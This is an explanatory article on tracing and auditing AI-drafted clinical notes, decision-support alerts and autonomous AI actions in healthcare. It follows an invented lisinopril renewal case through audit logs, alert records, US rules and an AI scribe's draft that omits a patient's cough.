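# Tracing and auditing AI-written medical records and autonomous AI actions in healthcare

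## What it takes to reconstruct a clinical decision

Traceability in healthcare is the ability to follow an entry in a patient's record, or an action taken on the patient's behalf, back to the information it was based on, the person or software that produced it, the software version and the authority for it. Hospitals, insurers, regulators and courts rely on it when they ask, sometimes years later, why a patient received a particular treatment. For most of the history of medical records, clinicians both made and recorded decisions, so reviewers worked from what clinicians had written and could remember. Software now drafts some clinical notes and, in a few places, performs clinical acts itself, such as renewing a prescription.

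In an invented case, a patient takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. A dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril and other ACE inhibitors, and the usual remedy is to switch to a drug from another class. At a routine visit, the patient mentions in passing a dry cough that has lasted some weeks. The prescription is then renewed unchanged. Months later the patient, still coughing, faints during a coughing fit, falls and breaks a hip. Someone, perhaps a hospital safety officer or an insurer's medical adviser, then has to find out how the renewal happened.

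### The reviewer's questions

The reviewer needs answers to six questions:

1. What information was available at the time? The record may have changed since, so the reviewer needs it as it stood on the day of the renewal, and needs to know whether the cough was in it.
2. Who or what decided? It may have been the doctor, a nurse working through a queue of renewal requests, or a program.
3. Which version of the software was running, if software took part? Vendors update their products, and the program on the clinic's computers today may behave differently from the one in use that day.
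4. What else did the decision-maker consider? A doctor who weighed a switch to another drug and rejected it made a different decision from one who never thought of it.
5. Under whose authority did the renewal go out? A doctor's own licence is one possibility, a standing protocol that lets nurses renew certain drugs is another.
6. Who could have stopped it, and did that person have a real chance to?

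The question about versions is the newest of these. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) divide the problem for health AI into data traceability, which covers where the training data came from and what people did to them, and model traceability, which covers the model's life from training to monitoring in use. They argue that existing documentation methods give a model no unique identity that an outsider can verify, and they propose a digital "passport" to supply one. Their tool serves medical imaging research. With such a passport, a reviewer could identify which program was running and how its makers built it, but would need a separate record of what the program did with one patient's data on a given day.

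### Traceability, audit, explainability and accountability

People often confuse four ideas when they argue about such reviews. Traceability is the ability to follow the trail back. In an audit, someone other than the author checks records or actions against a stated standard. Explainability is the degree to which people can get the reasons for a decision in terms they understand. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to answer for a decision and bear its consequences.

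The lisinopril renewal could have any one of these and lack another. If the clinic's system records which doctor's account sent the renewal, at what time and from which screen, but nobody ever looks at the record, the renewal is traceable but unaudited. A quality team might audit a sample of renewals against the standard that each patient must have a blood-pressure reading from the past year. The lisinopril renewal would pass even if it were untraceable, with nothing on file to show whether a doctor, a nurse or a program put it through. The cough could not have affected the result, because the standard concerns only blood pressure. A renewal program might display a clear explanation ("blood pressure at target, kidney function normal") while nobody accepts accountability, because the vendor, the clinic and the doctor each maintain that one of the others answers for the outcome. Accountability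 can also exist without an explanation, as when a doctor accepts full responsibility for a renewal she signed eight months ago but cannot say why she signed it.

AI agents are systems built on a language model that carry out a task in several steps by calling other software. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define auditability for agents as the requirement that their decisions and actions remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties throughout and after execution". Their report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In this definition, "reconstructible" means traceable. "Verifiable by authorised parties" adds the conditions for an audit, which are that outsiders with a right to inspect the log can do so and can tell whether anyone has tampered with it. Even a complete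 log would therefore fall short if the operator could rewrite it undetected.

Bengio and colleagues ask agent developers to log the inputs, each call to other software with its parameters, the outputs and outcomes, and the agent's reasoning traces, including plans it rejected. The rejected plans help show what else the decision-maker considered, although a written reasoning trace does not always match the process that produced the output. Other principles in the same document cover more of the reviewer's list. Traceable identity means that a reviewer can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Interruptibility means that human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. Legibility, which is close to explainability, means that people can understand the agent's decisions as well as reconstruct them. The companion report covers agents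 in general, not medical ones, and its contributors acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some of the ten principles than for others, so it is best read as a specification of what a reviewer ought to find.

### The clinician's note and the audit log

Reviewers of human decisions have had two main sources, both in the electronic health record (EHR), the system where a provider keeps patients' notes, results, orders and prescriptions.

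The clinician's note is the only place where a reviewer is likely to find the reasons for a decision. For example, "BP well controlled, continue lisinopril" states a decision and a reason for it. But the clinician writes the note after the decision, sometimes hours later, and chooses what to include partly for purposes other than explanation. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the US agency that runs Medicare introduced policies tying payment to documentation in 1995, and that its rules have shaped the content of physicians' notes since. Notes seldom mention which older documents the doctor opened, which options the doctor dismissed without comment, or the order of events.

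The other source is the audit log, a list that the EHR generates automatically. According to the *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, it tracks who entered the system, when, from where and what they did, including viewing parts of the chart, changing data and printing. Ordinary users never see it, but lawyers in malpractice cases do. In the lisinopril renewal example, suppose the patient had also reported the cough by telephone in March, and a receptionist had typed up the message. Unlike any note, the log might show that the doctor's account opened the medication list at 10:14, sent the renewal at 10:15 and never opened the message.

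US law requires such logs in very general terms. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects electronic patient information. Its audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), is a single sentence requiring healthcare organisations and their contractors to implement mechanisms "that record and examine activity" in systems containing such information (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). The standard does not specify which events a log must capture or how long it must be kept, and it does not mention clinical reasons. Neighbouring provisions require a unique name or number for tracking each user's identity, protection of the data against improper alteration, and access limited to the "persons or software programs" that hold access rights. The rule, which dates from 2003, therefore already allowed for software to have access, but the audit-control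 standard does not require logs to show which entries came from software. A companion provision, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, requires organisations to review audit logs and access reports regularly.

All of this serves security, for example by helping to catch an employee who reads a neighbour's chart. It was not designed for reviewers who want to reconstruct a treatment decision. The Security Rule may become more specific. Amendments proposed in January 2025 are still pending, and the US health department's agenda forecasts their publication for July 2027, a date that National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026) treats with some caution. The HIPAA overhaul that the department announced in November 2026 changed only the separate Privacy Rule, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major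 HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (2026).

In practice, the certification of EHR products does more to determine what a log contains. Every certified EHR must keep at least one log of when users view, edit or print any part of a patient's record, according to *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022). Many products keep other logs too, such as a record of who used which text template in which note. A year's logs at one institution can reach hundreds of gigabytes, and they are ambiguous. If a log shows a note open and then three minutes without activity, the doctor may have been reading or may have left the room. Rule and colleagues reviewed 102 studies that derived measures of EHR use from such logs, and only eight reported any validation of those measures.

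Researchers who have tried to trace decisions through logs report more obstacles. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of what primary care physicians did after opening an alert, reports difficulty recovering the record as it stood at the time, which the reviewer's opening question requires. It also warns that some sites delete logs after a limited period, and that an action soon after an alert does not prove that the alert caused it. Where several vendors' products work together, there may be no single log to consult. *Health Care Worker Usage of Large-Scale Health Information Exchanges in Japan* describes networks in which each product generally kept its own log in its own design, with user identifiers that did not match across systems. In the lisinopril case, the clinic, the pharmacy and the company that runs the connection between them could each have a separate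 log.

The log covers only what happens inside the system. If a patient mentions a cough and nobody types it in, the log does not record it. The remark is preserved only if the note includes it.

### How complete human records were

A fair assessment of AI-written records has to compare them with human-written records, which were never complete. To measure what human-written notes leave out, researchers have to record or observe the visit and compare it with the note. Few have done so, but their results are consistent.

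The study closest to the lisinopril case is *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers filmed 49 visits with 11 clinicians at five US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and compared the transcripts with the notes. They judged that 15 of the 49 notes (31%) adequately covered the biomedical matters the patient had raised, and 24 adequately covered those the clinician had raised. Close to half of the notes also contained information that should have been traceable to the conversation but was not. The sample was small, nearly all the patients were men, and everyone knew about the camera. In an earlier study that Weiner and colleagues summarise, trained actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits with 36 physicians. The notes omitted 455 findings and falsely reported 181, or roughly four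 omissions and nearly two false findings per visit. At these rates, a cough that a patient mentions in passing could easily be left out of the note.

Worse, the note might record that the patient had no cough when nobody had asked. Berdahl and colleagues had observers shadow nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient visits, telling the physicians that the study was about how they spent their time. Emergency notes include a review of systems, which lists the patient's symptoms by organ system, with cough under the lungs. Audio recordings confirmed 38.5% of the organ systems that the physicians had documented as reviewed, and observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented physical examinations that an onlooker could verify. A stock phrase accounts for part of the gap. Many notes stated that "all other systems" were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have reviewed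 all 14. When they ignored that phrase, the confirmed share of the review of systems rose to 54.2%. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ear, nose and throat. These physicians apparently did examine what mattered most and filled in the rest. That is somewhat reassuring about the care, but it doesn't much help a reviewer who needs to know whether anyone asked about a cough at a visit for blood pressure.

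Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals for *Lost in transcription*. They identified 1,230 points of discussion whose omission from the record would be likely to affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of these correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said on camera that she still felt nauseous, but her note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% among the junior doctors writing the notes, and experience did not explain the differences.

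Older evidence suggests that the long-standing weakness of medical records is leaving out what clinicians did. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review from 2009, includes a comparison of records with audio recordings of consultations, in which the records captured 31% of the smoking advice clinicians gave and 83% of the blood-pressure measurements they took. The records hardly ever included smoking advice that clinicians had not given. The later studies found much more unsupported content, and both Weiner and colleagues and Berdahl and colleagues point to templates and automatically inserted text as a likely source. That is plausible, but the studies looked at different settings and parts of the note, so they cannot establish a trend.

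Copying also makes a clinical decision harder to reconstruct, because a reviewer cannot easily tell when a copied statement was first made. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined every note written for adult patients at Penn Medicine, a large US health system, from 2015 to 2020. There were about 104 million notes, containing 33 billion words. They counted a word as copied if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. A little under half of the copied text came from a different author's note. The method misses paraphrase, so the true share of repeated content is probably higher. However, some matches between authors may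 reflect shared templates, and a single health system with many trainees may not be typical.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this to the need for a new document at each visit, not to carelessness. Clinicians copy text to keep lasting information in view, but this makes a statement harder to trace later. If a doctor carries forward the words "no cough" from a note written before the patient started lisinopril, a reviewer may find them in a dozen later notes and be unable to tell from the text in which cases, if any, the doctor asked the patient again.

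So an AI-written note that leaves out the cough may be no worse than what a hurried doctor would have written. Comparing AI-written and doctor-written notes overall requires measuring the error rates of both, ideally for the same kind of visit and against recordings.

### Software advises, writes or acts

Software can take part in the lisinopril renewal in three ways, and they leave the reviewer with different evidence.

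An AI system can advise the doctor through the EHR, for example by displaying a warning that a persistent cough may come from a drug the patient is taking. The doctor then decides whether to renew the prescription. If the system has kept the warning, a reviewer can compare it with what the doctor did.

An AI scribe is a program that records the consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. The doctor still decides what to prescribe, but whether a symptom such as a cough appears in the record now depends on the program as well as on the doctor's attention. There is also a recording of what the patient said, at least for a while, and earlier reviewers almost never had one.

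An AI agent can also receive a request to renew a prescription, check the patient's record and send the prescription to the pharmacy without a clinician approving that renewal first. Nobody wrote a note giving reasons, and no doctor can explain the decision, so a reviewer has only what the agent's developer and the clinic chose to log.

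## Decision support to 2023: software advises and a clinician decides

Until about 2023, most software involved in treatment decisions only gave advice, as an alert, a score or a recommendation. Such software is usually called decision support. The simplest kind applies a written rule, for example that a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy should not receive amoxicillin. A predictive tool calculates a score from many items in the record, using a formula fitted to data on earlier patients.

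### What an alert leaves behind

A complete record of an alert would include the patient data the software used, the version of the rule or model, the output, the time the alert appeared, and the clinician's response. Clinicians can usually dismiss, or "override", an alert, and many systems then prompt them to pick a reason from a short menu.

In the lisinopril case, suppose a nurse types "dry cough, 3 weeks" into the symptom list before the doctor comes in. When the doctor opens the renewal, a rule that checks for cough in patients on ACE inhibitors displays a warning suggesting another class of drug. The doctor picks "benefit outweighs risk" and sends the renewal anyway. With a complete alert record, a reviewer could partly answer each of the six questions.

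| Reviewer's question | What the alert record contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What information was available? | The entries that triggered the rule: lisinopril and the cough | Whatever else was in the chart that day |
| Who or what decided? | The doctor's account, with date and time | Whether someone else was using the account |
| Which software version? | The rule's version, if the hospital numbers its rules and keeps the old ones | Otherwise, how the rule worked that day |
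| What else did the decision-maker consider? | The suggestion to switch drugs, which was on the screen | Whether the doctor weighed it, and why she rejected it |
| Under whose authority? | An account tied to the doctor's own licence | Very little |
| Who could have stopped it? | The doctor, who had the warning before she sent the renewal | Whether she had time to read it |

The alert record shows that the cough was in the chart and that the system showed the doctor a warning about it when she renewed the drug, which is more than a reviewer could learn from most notes. But this evidence depends on the nurse having entered the cough. If she had not, nothing would show that an alert was missing, because record systems do not normally log alerts that fail to appear.

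The override reason is the weakest part of the record. A doctor who meets dozens of alerts a day can clear each one by choosing the first reason on the menu, which may have little to do with the patient. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of them. They checked a sample of the overrides against patients' charts and judged 53% appropriate, ranging from 12% for kidney function warnings to 92% for allergy warnings. An override is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, since many alerts deserve to be dismissed, and the recorded reason does not show whether a particular override was appropriate.

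Hospitals also change their alert rules, sometimes without knowing it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) describes an alert that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system. A second alert, for lead screening in children, stopped after someone accidentally edited the rule. Of the hospital chief medical information officers who responded to the paper's survey, 93% had seen at least one such malfunction. A reviewer who finds no alert on file therefore cannot assume that the rule was working that day. To check, the reviewer would need a dated history of the rule and of the drug codes it relied on.

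### Epic's sepsis model

A reviewer can read a written rule, but a hospital using a proprietary predictive model may have the score without knowing how the software reached it. The best-known example is a sepsis model that Epic, the largest US vendor of record systems, supplied to hundreds of hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 7% of the stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly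 chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.0. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the AUC was 0.63, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The last two figures are for the alert threshold that the Michigan team used, at which the model would have flagged 18% of all stays.

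Epic had reported better results, from 0.76 to 0.83 in studies at three sites, according to the meta-analysis *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The meta-analysis pooled three outside studies, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found a combined result of 0.65. Nearly all of the variation between results reflected real differences between hospitals, not chance. The outside studies also used three different alert thresholds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the full range of outside results at 0.47 to 0.83, from slightly worse than guessing to good.

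Epic has since replaced the model, so the 2021 figures no longer describe what it sells. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2, tested on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. That is a clear improvement, but the earlier studies covered different hospitals, so the gain may not all come from the new model. The researchers still found large differences between institutions, many alerts, and a low proportion of correct alerts. They advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

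Someone reviewing a single death from sepsis needs the patient's score, the model version and the hospital's alert threshold, all as they were on the day. A low score means one thing under version 1 and another under version 2, and whether a score of 6 set off an alert depended on the hospital's threshold. The Michigan study also showed that outsiders can audit a model without seeing its formula, as long as someone has stored its scores and the patients' outcomes. Such an audit gives an error rate for thousands of patients but cannot explain why one patient scored low.

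### The independent-review test

US law treats the clinician's ability to check a recommendation as a reason to regulate the software less. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that certain software no longer counts as a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, so its usual requirements do not reach software that qualifies. For decision support, the exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E), and the FDA divides it into four criteria:

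1. The software does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", in the statute's words as Hooper Lundy, a law firm, reproduces them, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

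Software has to meet all four to be exempt. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the exempt group "non-device" decision support and the group the FDA regulates "device" decision support. The lisinopril alert should pass easily, because the doctor can see the cough, the drug and the well-known link between them, and can reach her own view in seconds.

The FDA last updated its interpretation of the test in January 2026, issuing new guidance on 6 January and replacing it with another version on 29 January. One change concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options, which the 2022 guidance treated as failing the third criterion. Under the new guidance, according to Hooper Lundy, the FDA will not enforce its device requirements for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

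The other main change is in how the FDA treats urgent decisions, which the 2022 guidance covered under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA now considers urgency as part of independent review, reasoning that a clinician may be unable to check the basis of a recommendation when a decision is time-critical. The practical result is much the same, and Covington adds that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to National Law Review. A sepsis warning, meant to prompt treatment within hours, would probably fall outside the exclusion. A clinician renewing lisinopril at a routine visit would have time to check the recommendation.

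To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, according to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This would help a clinician decide how far to trust a tool in general, but for a proprietary score it falls well short of explaining why a particular patient scored 7.

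The test also concerns what a clinician could check at the time, and does not specify what must be stored. A tool could show the full basis for its suggestion, keep no copy and still qualify. Having the chance to review the basis does not mean the clinician did so. If the log shows that the doctor dismissed the cough alert after two seconds, she had little time to consider the basis the software gave her.

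### The disclosure rule and its removal

Another agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), came closer to requiring records of decision support. ONC sets the standards for certified record systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but most seek it because healthcare providers need certified systems to avoid Medicare payment cuts. ONC's HTI-1 rule gave vendors until the end of 2024 to make their certified systems disclose facts about their predictive tools.

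The rule's text, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 items for each predictive tool. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients and users, when clinicians should avoid it, how the developers chose the training data, how well it performed in tests, and how often the developer updates it. People in the field call the resulting disclosure a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

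The rule let vendors mark several items as unavailable, including external validation, results on the hospital's own patients, and the schedule for updates. A vendor could therefore comply without supplying the kind of evidence that the Michigan researchers had to produce themselves. Vendors had to fill in the card only for tools they supplied as part of their certified products. If a hospital bought a sepsis model from another company, the record system's vendor had to provide a place for the information but did not have to fill it in.

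A less noticed part of HTI-1 applies more directly to the lisinopril case. It requires certified systems to let users give feedback on alerts based on published evidence or guidelines, and to be able to export that feedback. The export must include at least the alert, the action taken, any comment from the user, the user's identity, the date and the location. That covers much of the trace of an overridden cough alert, but not the input values or the rule's version. HTI-1 set no matching requirement for predictive tools, so a reviewer could expect only a description of the product for those tools, not a record of the event.

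In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the model cards as part of a wider deregulatory rule, HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven more. The criteria to be removed included those for recording auditable events, protecting the log against tampering and producing audit reports (Federal Register, 2025). Certification would then no longer have required record systems to keep the audit logs that reviewers of human decisions already depend on.

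ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December 2026. It is narrower than the proposal, removing 14 criteria and revising seven. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule removes the model cards and the duty to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools. The rule keeps the feedback record for evidence-based alerts and the privacy and security criteria, including audit logs, though ONC intends to reconsider its approach to those criteria in future rules.

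The agency defends the removal mainly by citing low use and the burden on developers. When it proposed the change, it pointed to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Officials maintained that few clinicians had opened the cards, HealthDay (2026) reported in May. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that fewer requirements will leave developers more time for what providers need and bring more competitors into the market. In HealthDay's report, the general counsel of Abridge, which sells AI scribes, called the proposals a "necessary modernization", and a consultant to digital health firms argued that the old rules put too much burden on record systems.

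Hospitals and physicians objected. The American Hospital Association told ONC that information on how developers design and test a tool is critical for trust and patient safety, and the American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could increase liability costs, according to HealthDay. Vendors were divided. Other commenters argued that the work of vetting AI would pass to providers, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Commenters also warned that vendors might sell the lost functions back as premium features, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already, and that separate prices would at least make the cost visible. In its impact analysis,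 ONC assumes that developers will put their savings into new technology rather than lower prices.

The low use of the cards is weaker evidence against them than it appears. A doctor treating a patient has little reason to look up a model's training data. The more likely readers are the committee that decides whether to buy a tool and the reviewer who investigates a harm, and both might need the card only once. The cards had also been available for little more than a year when officials judged them. But vendors could leave important items blank, and no card recorded what a tool did for a particular patient. Removing the cards deprives reviewers of background information about the model, and hospitals that want it will have to ask for it in their contracts. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

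### An early exception: the autonomous eye test

One system went beyond advice before 2023. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs first. The software analyses medical images, so it fails the first criterion of the decision-support exclusion and had to go through FDA review as a device.

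The main evidence came from a trial at 10 US primary care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and had complete results for 819. They compared the software's results with grades from a specialist reading centre at the University of Wisconsin, which assessed more extensive images of the same eyes without knowing the software's results. The software detected 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity), wrongly clearing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The targets set in advance were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose eyes could be photographed adequately. Abràmoff founded the company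 that makes the test, and the company paid for the trial, but the independent grading limits how far that could have affected the results.

If a patient loses sight after an all-clear, a reviewer can check the result in a way that was impossible for the lisinopril renewal. The software answers one question, and eye specialists have an agreed scale for grading the answer. The photographs are its only clinical input, so if the clinic has kept them, a specialist can grade the same images years later without needing to know what the patient said. The FDA authorised a fixed model that does not learn from new patients. The company can therefore replay the test by running the same version on the stored photographs to see whether it gives the same result.

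A replay is possible only if the clinic keeps the images and the version number, and the company keeps old versions of the software working. It can only confirm what the software did, so the specialist has to judge from the images whether the result was wrong. If it was, responsibility is clearer than usual, because the company has accepted liability for the test's performance.

The lisinopril renewal has none of these advantages. The relevant facts may be spread across notes, telephone messages and a conversation, and two competent doctors could disagree about whether a mild cough justified changing the drug.

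## From 2023, software drafts the clinical note

A patient's passing remark about a cough used to be lost unless someone wrote it down. AI scribes work from audio of the consultation, so the remark can now be kept in a file even if nobody types it.

Speech software is much older than AI scribes. With dictation, the doctor decides what to say and the program types it. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, trace AI scribes back to such tools and link the recent surge of interest to large language models, which can turn a rambling conversation into text organised like a clinical note. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, examine five US academic health systems that began introducing AI scribes in June 2023.

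### From sound to signed note

Commercial products differ in detail but share a sequence of steps, which Kuhn (2026) describes in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. Each step works only on the output of the one before, so if the software transcribes a word incorrectly at the start, no later step checks the conversation to correct it.

A microphone, usually in a phone, tablet or laptop, captures the sound, and the device converts it into numbers. Anything that nobody says aloud is lost, such as when the patient points to her throat or the doctor listens to her chest without describing the findings. Noise and distance from the microphone can make speech unclear. Some products store the sound as a recording. Others process it as it arrives and may leave no recording for a reviewer to play back.

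Speech recognition then turns the sound into words by estimating which sequence of words best fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data. When people speak fast, interrupt each other or use drug names, several sequences may fit. A wrong choice still comes out as ordinary words, so a reviewer may need to compare the transcript with the recording to notice it. The risk is probably greater for some patients. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for white patients, although it did not test complete scribe products.

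The software also has to work out who said what. It groups stretches of speech by voice and labels them as the doctor's, the patient's or someone else's. Consultations at Singapore General Hospital may mix English with Mandarin or Malay, so *Note Buddy*, a scribe the hospital built, identifies both the speaker and the language of each word, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. A wrong label can change the meaning even when every word is correct. A doctor's question about a cough can become the patient's report of one, or a father's heart attack can become the patient's own. Someone listening to the recording could usually tell who spoke, because the voices differ.

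The language model receives the labelled transcript and instructions about the note's format, then writes the draft by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It selects, condenses and rearranges the material, so it can omit a mention of a cough that the earlier steps transcribed correctly. It can also add material. Kuhn lists unsupported findings, symptoms that the patient denied but the draft reports as present, and more certainty than the doctor expressed. A reviewer can find these changes by comparing the draft with the transcript.

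The instructions given to an AI scribe may vary from one doctor to the next, which makes its drafts harder to explain. In a palliative care pilot, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, each trainee doctor wrote a "base prompt" that set the organisation, content and style of the notes. Michael Attilio, chief medical information officer of Rome Health in upstate New York, writes some of the prompts for his colleagues, who use a scribe called Heidi. He told TechTarget for *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes* that "we can give Heidi whatever instructions we want". A doctor who asks for short notes about the main problem may well get drafts that leave out incidental symptoms. To trace an omission to the instructions, a reviewer would need a copy of those in use on the day the note was drafted.

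The reviewer would also need the software version, which the clinic may not know. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the vendor controls the tool and can update it without notice, so nobody can guarantee that it works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. In their trial at the University of Wisconsin, they tracked documentation measures over rolling two-week periods to catch sudden changes. This can reveal a change across thousands of notes, but it does not identify which version produced a particular draft.

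The doctor then edits the draft. Researchers at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne had the transcript, draft and final note for 248 emergency department visits. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors added 18,140 words to drafts totalling about 44,600, and deleted only 2,274. Of their 872 additions, 722 (83%) were of information already in the transcript, which the software had captured but left out of the draft.

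The Melbourne figures have limitations. The researchers matched the additions to the transcript automatically, some doctors had dictated part of the visit to the scribe, and the paper lists the scribe's maker as an author affiliation. The count also includes only what doctors noticed and put back. Still, the study shows how much a reviewer can learn from having all three texts.

When the doctor signs the note, it enters the record under her name, and without a label a later reader may not know that software wrote any of it. Each note in the Melbourne study began and ended with a line identifying it as AI-generated, as the hospital's ethics approval required. Even with such a label, a reader needs a copy of the draft to tell the doctor's words from the software's.

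### The lisinopril visit with an AI scribe

Suppose the doctor uses a scribe at the visit where the patient mentions the cough. While the doctor fits the blood-pressure cuff, the patient says she has had a dry cough for a few weeks and blames dust from building work at home. The doctor is watching the gauge and does not follow it up. Later the doctor asks whether the tablets are causing any trouble, and the patient says they are fine.

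The draft reads: "Hypertension, well controlled. Tolerating lisinopril well. No chest pain or breathlessness. Continue current dose, review in six months." The doctor corrects one digit in the blood-pressure reading, signs the note and renews the prescription.

This note looks complete. It covers symptoms, assessment and plan, and the patient did say that the tablets were fine. A reviewer with only the signed note would conclude that she had no side effects, but the other files, if they still exist, lead to a different conclusion.

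| File | What it contains about the cough | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The patient's remark, in her own voice | She mentioned the cough at this visit |
| Transcript with speaker labels | The remark, correctly attributed to her | Speech recognition worked |
| Template and instructions | A request for brief notes on the main problem | A possible reason for the omission |
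| Draft note | Nothing | The cough was already missing when the doctor began to read |
| Edit history | One corrected digit | The doctor changed the draft but did not restore the cough |
| Signed note | Nothing | No sign that anything is missing |

Only the recording and the transcript contain the cough. If the clinic and the vendor have deleted both, the case looks the same as one in which the patient never mentioned a cough. Kuhn points out that vendors or health systems may keep recordings, transcripts and drafts outside the clinical record, so a reviewer who requests only the patient's chart may never see them. The length of time these files are kept varies.

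The doctor could easily miss the omission because she had to remember the cough to notice it was missing, and she had barely registered it. A false statement would have been there in the draft for her to disagree with. The draft's smooth prose may also have discouraged close reading. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five products in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors.

A doctor typing her own note might also have left out the cough. Weiner and colleagues checked notes against recordings and found that many left out things patients had raised. But an ordinary visit would have had no recording to show the omission. An AI scribe therefore gives a reviewer a better chance of finding it than a typed note does, if somebody keeps the files.

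### When the draft becomes the record

When a doctor signs a note drafted by scribe software, the software's text becomes her own account of the visit, and she declares it accurate. A reviewer reading the signed note therefore can't compare the software's output with the doctor's judgment, the way they could compare a decision-support alert with the doctor's decision.

The omission can also prevent the cough alert from appearing, because the alert depends on an entry in the record. This happens if nothing other than the scribe would have recorded the cough. The audit log would show the doctor opening the draft, signing it and sending the renewal, with no sign of a problem.

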